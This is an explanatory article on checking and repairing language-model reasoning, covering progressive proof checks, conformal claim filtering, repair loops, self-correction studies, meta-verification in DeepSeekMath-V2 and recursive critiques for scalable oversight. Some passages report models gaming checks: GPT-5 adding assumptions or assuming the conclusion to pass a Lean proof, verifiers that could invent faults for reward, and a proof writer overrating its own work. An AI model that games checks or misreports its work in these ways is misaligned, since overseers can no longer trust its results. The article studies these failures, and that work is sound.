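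The simplest version repeats a check of the whole proof. The progressive version looks more closely each time:

1. The model checks the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately.
3. If both halves pass, it checks each quarter.

The process stops once a round finds an error, so catching an obvious mistake takes few checks. With three rounds, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. A minimum length keeps the pieces from becoming too small to judge.

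The researchers tested this on 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems that people had graded, counting only solutions with full marks as correct. They measured balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. With GPT-5-mini, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
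| One check | 91.7% | About 66% | 0.768 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85.0% | 81.6% | 0.833 |

The 66% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. The progressive version reduced false acceptances from about 34% to 18% but increased false rejections from 8.3% to 15%.

Some of those false rejections were not mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which the progressive method had rejected a proof that the graders considered correct:

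| Model | Cases reviewed | Nonsense | Minor fault | Critical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 named a real fault in 18 of 20 cases, though half of these were typos or other easily fixed errors. Whether such an error justifies rejection depends on the purpose of the check. Of the 20 faults the smaller Qwen model reported, 18 were nonsense. Rejecting work for any reported fault therefore suits a model that is usually right about faults, but it can make a weak verifier much worse at recognizing correct work.

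The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revise its proofs in response to the checks. It scored 13 of 42 points without any checks, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof per round, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive version also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the version with twelve whole-proof checks. The test was small, and on one problem both checked versions scored lower than the unchecked one.

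A verifier can limit false rejections by confirming a suspected flaw before rejecting the proof, as the system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) does. That system caught the flaw in all 10 invalid research-level proofs and accepted 8 of 11 valid ones. The three it did not accept relied on unstated conventions. For example, one problem's stated condition allowed certain matrix entries to be zero, which would make a division in the proof impossible, but experts normally assume these entries are positive.

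### How likely is an accepted proof to be correct?

A verifier's error rates don't show how far to trust a proof that it accepts. That also depends on the base rate, the share of correct proofs among those it checks. Bayes' rule, used earlier to weigh agreement between two models, combines the two. For a single verifier, Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, writes it as:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of correct proofs accepted ÷ share of flawed proofs accepted).

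For the progressive check with GPT-5-mini, the ratio is 0.850 ÷ 0.184, or about 4.6. For a single check it is about 2.7. If these rates hold for 1,000 new proofs, the results are very different for two base rates:

| | 500 of 1,000 proofs correct | 100 of 1,000 proofs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted by the progressive check | 425 | 85 |
| Flawed proofs accepted by the progressive check | 92 | 166 |
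| Chance that an accepted proof is correct | 82% | 34% |
| The same chance with a single check | 73% | 23% |

When only one proof in ten is correct, about two thirds of the proofs that pass the better check are still flawed. Reducing false acceptances would help most. Halving the false-acceptance rate would raise the chance that an accepted proof is correct from 34% to 51%, while accepting every correct proof, instead of 85% of them, would raise it to only 38%. The check's error rates may also change with the base rate, since harder problems can produce fewer correct proofs and subtler mistakes.

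In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) applied an AI system to 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. They used AI checks to narrow down the results before experts judged them. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the system proposed solutions to 212 of the problems, and mathematicians could mark 200 of these solutions as correct or incorrect. The project addressed only 13 of the problems. The AI checks meant the experts didn't have to read hundreds of failed attempts, but experts still had to determine which of the remaining solutions were correct.

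Trying again after each rejection doesn't remove the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) points out that if a system keeps generating proofs until one passes, the chance that the accepted proof is correct approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. For problems like those in the last column, precision would still be 34%, and the system would need about four attempts on average to get a proof accepted.

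Adding different checks can help more. Aksu shows that if the checks make errors independently, each check a proof passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by that check's ratio. With a base rate of 10%, a proof that passes five independent checks, each with a ratio of 4.6, would be more than 99% likely to be correct. But if each check accepts 85% of correct proofs, only 44% of correct proofs would pass all five.

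### Keeping the claims that hold up

Rejecting a whole answer can discard a lot of correct reasoning. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) instead delete doubtful claims until the remaining text meets a chosen error rate. They call an answer coherently factual if every claim in it can be deduced from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it.

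Earlier filters judged each claim separately, so they could delete a claim but keep a later step that relied on it. In a problem about the slope of a line, one such filter deleted the second of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which set the two equal. Rubin-Toles and colleagues prevent this by having GPT-4o draw a graph of which claims depend on which others. When the filter deletes a claim, it also deletes everything that depends on it. In the seating argument from earlier, deleting the assumption that no pupil is using one of the tickets already sold would also delete the total of 245 people and the conclusion that five won't get a seat.

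The method gives each claim a risk score, based on how rarely the claim appears in five other answers to the same question. It then sets the cut-off with a statistical technique called conformal prediction:

1. People label the claims in a set of n example answers.
2. For each answer, the method finds how high the cut-off could go before the remaining text contains a false or unsupported claim.
3. It picks a cut-off that is safe for enough of the examples. With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, this means at least 90 of them.
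4. It applies this cut-off to new answers.

If α is the allowed error rate, the guarantee is

P(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≥ 1 − α.

On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met this standard when the filter kept around 80% of the claims. When 85% of the answers met it, the filter kept nearly 90% of the claims.

The guarantee assumes that the new questions and answers are exchangeable with the examples, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix and that their order doesn't matter. The guarantee may fail if users start asking harder questions or the developer changes the model. It also applies only to the average across questions, so a filter with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong 2% of the time on algebra and 30% of the time on geometry.

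The standard depends on the people who label the examples, who decide what counts as a fact and how large a step can be. A poor graph can make the filter delete more than necessary, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee if the labellers judge the filtered text directly. For one set of word problems, the researchers reduced the labelling work by assuming the graphs were correct, and the error rates did not fully match the targets.

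The guarantee does not cover completeness, since a filter could avoid every error by deleting everything. With an allowed error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free answers still contained a correct final answer, so the method is most useful when a partial argument has value.

### The price of never accepting a wrong step

The conformal filter uses a fixed set of examples, whereas Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that learns as it works. It processes traces one at a time, predicts where the first wrong step is, and then receives the correct answer from an expert. It starts with n candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is always right. The researchers ask how many mistakes the verifier must make before it stops making them.

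If the verifier is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the rules that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so a verifier that starts with n rules makes at most log₂ n mistakes, or 9 for 1,000 rules. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject any step that even one remaining rule forbids. In the worst case, it rejects n − 1 correct steps, or 999 for 1,000 rules.

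In the worst case, exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong, and each rule forbids a different one. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step may reject 999 correct steps before it knows which one is wrong. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one and make no mistakes after that, which reduces the total from 999 mistakes to 1.

The benefit depends on the rules. For some puzzles in which the verifier learns which moves are legal, avoiding all false acceptances doesn't increase the worst-case total. But in one geometric example, the number of false rejections has no limit unless the verifier is allowed a certain number of false acceptances. Balcan and colleagues define a quantity, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, that gives the lowest achievable worst-case total for any set of rules and any permitted number of false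 acceptances. They also solve the version in which each kind of mistake has its own penalty.

The trained verifier can then improve a weak generator. A generator with a 50% chance of getting each step right completes a 20-step trace correctly about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries per step, it succeeds about 98% of the time. With a learned verifier, false acceptances determine how often the system produces a wrong trace, while false rejections mainly make it answer "I don't know" more often. These results assume that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that an expert can identify the first wrong step during training.

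## Repairing a failed step and checking again

When a trace fails, the system can repair it by keeping the part that passed and rewriting the rest. It can also start again from the question, but this discards any correct work along with the error.

### The repair loop

1. Find the first failed step.
2. Keep the steps before it.
3. State what is wrong with the failed step.
4. Have the model write a new step and continue from there.
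5. Check the new step and everything that depends on it.
6. Stop when every step passes or the system reaches a limit.

Suppose the seating argument from earlier had multiplied three coaches by 20 pupils and got 50. The total would then be 235 people, and everyone would have a seat. The multiplication is the first failed step. Correcting it to 60 changes the total to 245 and reverses the conclusion, so both need another check. The earlier verdicts on the hall's capacity and the ticket count still hold because neither figure depends on the multiplication.

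*STRIDE* (2026) defines the restart point as the first failed step, t* = min{t : step t fails}. Cutting the trace after this point leaves an error in the text that the model continues from, while cutting it earlier only discards some correct steps.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested a repair loop called Thought-ICS, in which a model looks for an error in its reasoning, cuts the reasoning there, and restarts from the prefix that remains. They relied on a panel of three Claude models to identify the first error. Restarting from an error-free prefix led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from one that still contained an error. The models also located their errors more reliably when they had written one labelled thought at a time. Depending on the model, 36–90% of cuts in these structured traces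 left an error-free prefix, compared with 17–67% in ordinary unstructured traces.

### How LogicTrack checks and repairs each step

*LogicTrack* runs the loop while the model is still reasoning. The model must write each step in three parts:

- **Context:** the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses.
- **Explanation:** background assumptions, such as "a father is a parent".
- **Conclusion:** the new claim.

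GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and the solver Z3 tests whether the context and explanation entail the conclusion. The step's reward combines two scores:

reward = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × validity,

where λ sets the balance. Fidelity is 1 if the formulas stay true to the given premises, add only acceptable common knowledge and don't contradict each other. Otherwise it is 0. Validity is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises contradict it or the translation keeps failing. If the solver reaches neither verdict, the step gets partial credit, α.

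The system moves to the next step if the current one scores at least 0.8 and the average score so far is at least 0.5. With λ = 0.5, an undecided step would need an α of at least 0.6 to pass. If the step fails, the model gets the verified steps and a short description of the fault, then retries up to two times. If the retries also fail, the system accepts the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so a finished trace can still contain failed steps.

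The researchers tested seven models on eight sets of questions about logic, law, science and everyday inference. The last two columns show what they call verified utility, the share of all questions with both a right answer and a fully verified trace.

| Model | Accuracy without LogicTrack | Accuracy with it | Verified utility without it | Verified utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.96% | 81.12% | 19.36% | 27.25% |
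| GPT-4o-mini | 70.68% | 78.49% | 21.51% | 46.61% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.50% | 70.44% | 26.07% | 39.68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.06% | 56.81% | 9.24% | 32.75% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.64% | 52.75% | 18.41% | 29.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.29% | 70.60% | 16.33% | 35.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.02% | 75.06% | 23.82% | 41.43% |

Verified utility rose much more than accuracy, partly because the loop keeps rewriting steps until they pass the same check used to calculate verified utility. Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain in accuracy came from two question sets. It answered 98 more questions correctly overall, including 51 more artificial logic puzzles from ProofWriter and 35 more tax-law questions from SARA.

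### What the losses show

Accuracy fell in 18 of the 56 combinations of model and question set. On LogiQA, which tests logical reading of short passages, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61.93% to 54.55%, even though the share of steps that failed verification dropped from 46% to 16%. On QASC, a set of science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 84.93% to 75.34%, while the share of steps that failed verification dropped from 45% to 16%.

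Steps that suit a solver therefore don't always lead to the right answer, possibly because a passage may require judging what the writer probably meant. A model that has to make every inference strict may settle for a narrower reading that can be proved. The LogiQA loss was 13 questions out of 176, and some of it may also be due to chance.

An experiment on SARA separated the two parts of the reward. With the fidelity score alone, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.0%, close to the 73.2% it reached with both scores. Llama did slightly better with fidelity alone than with both. The solver mainly made more steps verifiable. The baseline was a single answer, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from extra attempts.

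### Training on recorded backtracks

The researchers also turned LogicTrack's records into about 6,000 training examples. A typical example contains the verified steps, a rejected step, a backtrack marker, and the verified continuation. Others contain several corrections or none. The researchers wanted to teach a model to notice a bad step and return to it without a solver.

In one puzzle about invented creatures, a trained model wrote that zumpuses "are dull and cannot be cold", which doesn't follow. It then produced the marker and continued correctly with "Alex is a yumpus".

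Training raised Llama's accuracy to 68.1% and Mistral's to 63.1%, well above their scores with the live loop. But the share of steps that failed verification, averaged over all the questions, also rose, from 42% to about 45% for Llama and from 38% to about 47% for Mistral. Practice on similar questions may explain part of the gain in accuracy. On SARA, the only set not used for training, Llama improved by about ten percentage points over its untrained version, while Mistral lost about eight.

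### The dispute over self-correction

LogicTrack gives the model a solver's findings. A cheaper approach is to ask the model to look again, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier successes had depended on outside help. The earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop once an answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil it. The table shows what happened with and without the key:

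| Model and questions | First answer | Two rounds of self-correction | Self-correction with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The models often failed to recognize whether their reasoning was correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also found that models struggled to find errors but could often fix an error once someone told them where it was.

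*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error presented as someone else's but miss the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

Reasoning models already reconsider their answers without being asked, but this rarely changes the result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the reflections that eight such models wrote after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced a right answer with an equivalent one, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points.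 In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting.

More recent results are better for some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models by asking them to revise their answers. On puzzles that require finding true/false values that satisfy a long logical formula, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them into the formula. Revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

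On Humanity's Last Exam, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revising an answer with generating a new one, so some of the gains may come from simply having another attempt.

Whether revision helps overall depends on how often the first answer is right. If the starting accuracy is a, and revision fixes a share f of wrong answers and breaks a share b of right ones, accuracy changes by

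(1 − a)f − ab,

which is positive only when a < f ÷ (f + b). When Samanta and colleagues let models judge their own work, the loop fixed 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones. At those rates, revision would help a model that starts below about 73% accuracy and harm one that starts above it. *MatSciBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in materials science, where self-correction did more damage on easy questions than on hard ones.

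The 2023 conclusion is therefore too broad for current models, but its explanation has held up well. Asking a model to think again helps when it can check an answer more reliably than it can produce one.

### New information or another attempt?

Feedback can give a model new information, such as a solver's counterexample or a source that contradicts a premise, but asking "Are you sure?" does not. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes abandoning a right answer after pushback without evidence from correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence. A good repair system should discourage the first without preventing the second.

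Even informative feedback should be tested against a fresh attempt to see whether it does better. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports that verifier feedback raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% to 79.7%. But this compares a first response with the best result after revision, so the gain includes any benefit from trying again.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the two using mathematical proofs in Lean. They started from failed proofs, varied what the next prompt contained, and gave each model four tries per problem:

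| Content of the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, solved out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
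| The same, with the correct error message but no failed proof | 41 | 30 |

DeepSeek-Prover and Qwen both did worse when shown the failed proof, partly because they copied it, which DeepSeek-Prover did in 60.8% of its attempts. The correct error message helped Qwen recover, mostly on problems where the failed proof used an obsolete version of Lean's syntax. But no kind of feedback clearly outperformed a fresh attempt.

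Studies disagree on whether models should repair failed code or start again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that small models rewrote nearly the same program in 33–68% of retries when they could see the failed one, and that fresh attempts did as well or better with far fewer tokens. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair used 11–54% fewer tokens than fresh sampling and worked at least as well for three of four models. Its design may favour repair, because repair could stop at the first success while fresh sampling drew five samples.

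These experiments gave the model a whole failed attempt. Step-by-step repair can instead provide only the verified steps and a description of the error, much as LogicTrack does. The verifier in SAFE also adds guidance on correcting the step. In Thought-ICS, passing the model's own diagnosis to the next attempt nearly doubled the gain for the GPT-OSS models, but smaller models had trouble using it.

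### How repair goes wrong

A model can pass a check by changing the problem. VeriCoT's revisions, for example, made traces easier to verify without making the answers much more accurate. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) found a more serious case. They had GPT-5 translate logic problems into Lean, then told it to prove the result without changing the translation. In 107 of 909 runs, it added new assumptions. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion. It tended to add assumptions after failed proof attempts.

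A program can easily catch such changes by comparing the premises before and after the repair. This comparison would miss mistakes made in the original translation, which were the more common problem with DeepSeek-R1. When GPT-5 translated and proved in a single pass, the researchers found little sign of gaming.

The translator can also repair an error it should report. *LeanSide* (2026) checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In some cases the incorrect step would not run in Lean, so the program automatically retried the translation and corrected the student's mistake without reporting it.

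Self-correction can ruin a correct answer when the model reports an error that doesn't exist. In *MatSciBench*, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and such false reports caused 69.6% of the cases in which a right answer became wrong. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a model that correctly counted 220 possibilities, then raised the possibility of overcounting and changed its answer to 198. Keeping the original answer until the revised one passes an independent check reduces this risk.

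Repair can also stall when a model keeps rechecking its work without finishing, as Qwen3-4B did in a trace shown in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Inserting an instruction into the model's own text didn't help, but putting the same instruction in a new user message led it to the right answer.

### Restart or repair?

Suppose a 20-step trace fails at step 15, and each new step has an independent 95% chance of being right. A restart writes 20 steps and succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Repair writes only the last six and succeeds with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Dividing the steps per attempt by the chance of success gives the expected number of steps needed:

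| Strategy | Steps per attempt | Chance of success | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 20 | 36% | 56 |
| Repair from step 15 | 6 | 74% | 8 |
| Repair from step 15, if the model gets that step right only 20% of the time | 6 | 15% | 39 |
| Repair from step 3, if the trace failed there | 18 | 40% | 45 |

Repair saves the most computation when the error comes late. In this example, it takes less than a fresh attempt unless the chance of getting step 15 right falls below about 14%, which could happen if the model keeps copying its mistake. The table leaves out the computation needed to check steps and reread earlier text, which can be large. In Li and Li's longer experiments, each repair attempt with Qwen had about 9,100 tokens of input, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt.

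The calculation also assumes that the first 14 steps are right. If the verifier missed an error among them, repairing from step 15 may never produce a sound argument. After two or three failed repairs at the same step, it makes sense to go back to an earlier step or start again.

### When to stop

The simplest way to prevent endless repair is to set a fixed limit on attempts. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that each round of revision brought a smaller improvement while costs rose steadily. Stopping at a threshold chosen to balance improvement against cost worked better than always running the same number of rounds.

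Another reason to stop revising is that the text has stopped changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly revise research abstracts and found that most edits came in the first few rounds. Stable text doesn't show that the reasoning is correct, however, because a model can settle on a mistake.

If a step still fails when the loop reaches its limit, the system can return the verified part and mark the rest as unverified. LogicTrack instead accepts the best failed candidate, which always produces an answer, so anyone using that answer needs to see which steps were accepted despite failing the check.

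## Checking the verifier

Suppose the seating argument from earlier says that three coaches with 20 pupils each bring 50 people, and a verifier rejects it because "the hall seats only 200". The argument is wrong because the coaches bring 60 people, but the verifier has invented its reason, as the hall seats 240. This does no harm if only the verdict is used. A repair loop would pass the comment to the model, though, and the model might change the capacity to 200 and leave the multiplication uncorrected. Training a model on such comments would also teach it to invent faults.

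Meta-verification checks whether the faults that a verifier reports are real and whether they justify its verdict.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured how often verifiers reject a flawed proof without explaining correctly what is wrong with it. Experts checked 888 AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics and noted the errors in each. Eleven models then judged the same proofs and gave their reasons, and another model compared those reasons with the experts' notes. This comparison is fairly easy with the notes at hand, and its results agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven models:

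| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Across all eleven, the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the reason given was also right. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation.

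Even an accurate comment can mislead if a system stores it without its context. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory and saved useful results, called lemmas, in a library for later attempts. It extracted lemmas from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of the 93 it added came from reviews of rejected arguments. One reads, "Balancing p with ½ − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The arithmetic is right, but the equation belongs to the argument that the reviewer was refuting. The lemma looks like an established fact about the problem to a model that retrieves it later. Of the library's 1,469 answers to the models searching for proofs, 11.8% cited at least one lemma of this kind. The researchers did not measure whether this caused any errors.

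The same system recorded technical failures as rejections. A proof needed approval from three models, and in 10 of the 12 rounds of review, one of them returned an error or an unreadable response. No proof could have passed in those rounds, but the system showed the operator only a rejection.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made meta-verification part of the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. The model writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language, without a reference solution or a proof assistant.

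Its verifier lists the faults it finds and gives the proof one of three scores:

- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or omitted details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

Experts scored a sample of proofs in the same way. In the first stage of training, the verifier's reward for each proof was

R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

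where s′ is the verifier's score and s the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave 0.5 and the verifier gives 0, the reward is 0.5.

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the reported faults exist. Given a proof with a fatal error, the verifier could describe an imaginary one, give a score of 0 and earn the full reward. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to reproduce those scores. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. Its own score, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

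R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

An analysis that the meta-verifier scores 0 now earns nothing, even if the verdict is right.

With this reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier assigned the quality scores, and the verifier had been trained to earn high scores from it. Part of the rise may therefore reflect analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly rather than analyses that are correct. Scores from experts who had not seen the meta-verifier's verdicts would settle this, but the paper reports none for this comparison.

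Kong and colleagues provide some independent evidence that rewarding a verifier for good reasons also improves its verdicts. They trained one verifier with rewards for its verdicts alone and another with rewards for its reasons too, then compared their verdicts with the experts' on 94 proofs kept out of training. The verifier rewarded for both caught 72.1% of the flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and each accepted about 66% of the correct ones. With so few proofs, the difference could be partly due to chance.

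**Honest self-assessment.** When the proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both tasks:

R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score).

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score works like the verifier's reward, combining how close the model's score is to the verifier's with the quality of the model's analysis. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately and 0 if the model calls it perfect.

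**Automatic labelling.** As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers replaced expert labels with this procedure:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications. The analysis stands if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If at least k of them stand, the proof gets that score.
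4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8 and k is 2, and six analyses find nothing wrong while two give a score of 0. If the meta-verifications confirm both zeros, the proof gets a 0, even though most analyses passed it. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped from the data.

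This procedure filters out invented faults, but it can't find a fault that every analysis missed. A proof with such a fault is labelled 1, and the next verifier is trained to accept it. More analyses help only if they don't all miss the same faults, and the shared errors described earlier make that doubtful. Shao and colleagues used the procedure without human labels in the last two rounds of training. They write that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no rate of agreement.

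**Searching until a proof passes 64 checks.** For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then repeated the following steps:

1. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
2. Pair each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults.
3. Write a revised proof for each pair, which makes 512 in total, and add them to the pool.

The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

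| Contest | Fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The third is 118 points out of 120, where the best human score was 90. The grading matters because one model wrote, revised and checked all these proofs. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed the 64 checks, so the verifier did not reject the correct ones. For the other four problems, the model "typically" identified the real faults in its proofs, so a flawed proof may also have passed all 64 checks, which would be the most serious mistake.

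### Critiques of critiques

If a verifier needs a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier might need checking too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hope to use this regress. They start from the common view that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. A critique is also a piece of work, so criticizing a critique should be easier still, and each further level should be easier than the last. People could then judge only the top-level critique to supervise an AI system whose work they couldn't check directly.

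In one set of experiments, a critic sees a question and two answers, explains which answer is better reasoned, and gives their own answer. A second-level critic sees the question, both answers and two such critiques, then gives another answer. Thirty-two graduates did this with sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In school mathematics, their accuracy rose from 66.3% when answering alone to 82.5% as critics, 90.6% at the second level and 93.8% at the third. In English reading, it rose from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2% at the same stages.

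Later critics benefit from more accumulated work, so the researchers also compared each level with a vote that took about the same total effort. Across five subjects, second-level critics beat a vote among first-level critics by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. The third level, tested in two subjects, beat the best such vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics.

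Next, the graduates judged the work of two Qwen2.5 models on questions that the models answered better than they did:

| Questions and model | Model's own answers | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
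| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the AI output they were judging, which is encouraging for human oversight. But most of the gain over working alone came from simply seeing the model's answers. In three of the four rows, the last level was worse than the one before it by one to three questions.

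When AI models filled every level, their critiques seldom improved much on the first answers. The researchers looked more closely at two small models, using questions the models often got wrong. When both of its inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer 1.1% of the time at the first level, 1.6% at the second and 1.3% at the third. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 13.6%, 4.8% and 2.7%. These models are old and weak by current standards, but the result shows how a mistake that gets past the lower levels can survive the higher ones.

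The experiments also don't quite test the hypothesis that a critique is easier to judge than an answer. Every critic had to answer the original question, so the scores measure whether earlier critiques help people answer it.

When a critic identifies an error in a specific line of a proof, a reviewer can easily judge the critique because they only have to examine that line. But if the critic reports no errors, the reviewer must either reread the whole proof, which is no easier than the first check, or trust that the critic missed nothing. A second reviewer checking the first would face the same choice. Adding reviewers can therefore filter out false reports of errors, but it can't make a report of no errors count as evidence that the proof is correct unless someone rechecks the proof itself.

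A chain of critiques can end without requiring further trust when a critique includes conclusive evidence of an error. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires each critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a violated constraint, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. For the coach error, the witness is 3 × 20 = 60. The lack of a witness doesn't prove that an argument is right.

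### Measuring a verifier

The direct way to find out what a verifier misses is to test it on reasoning that people have already checked.

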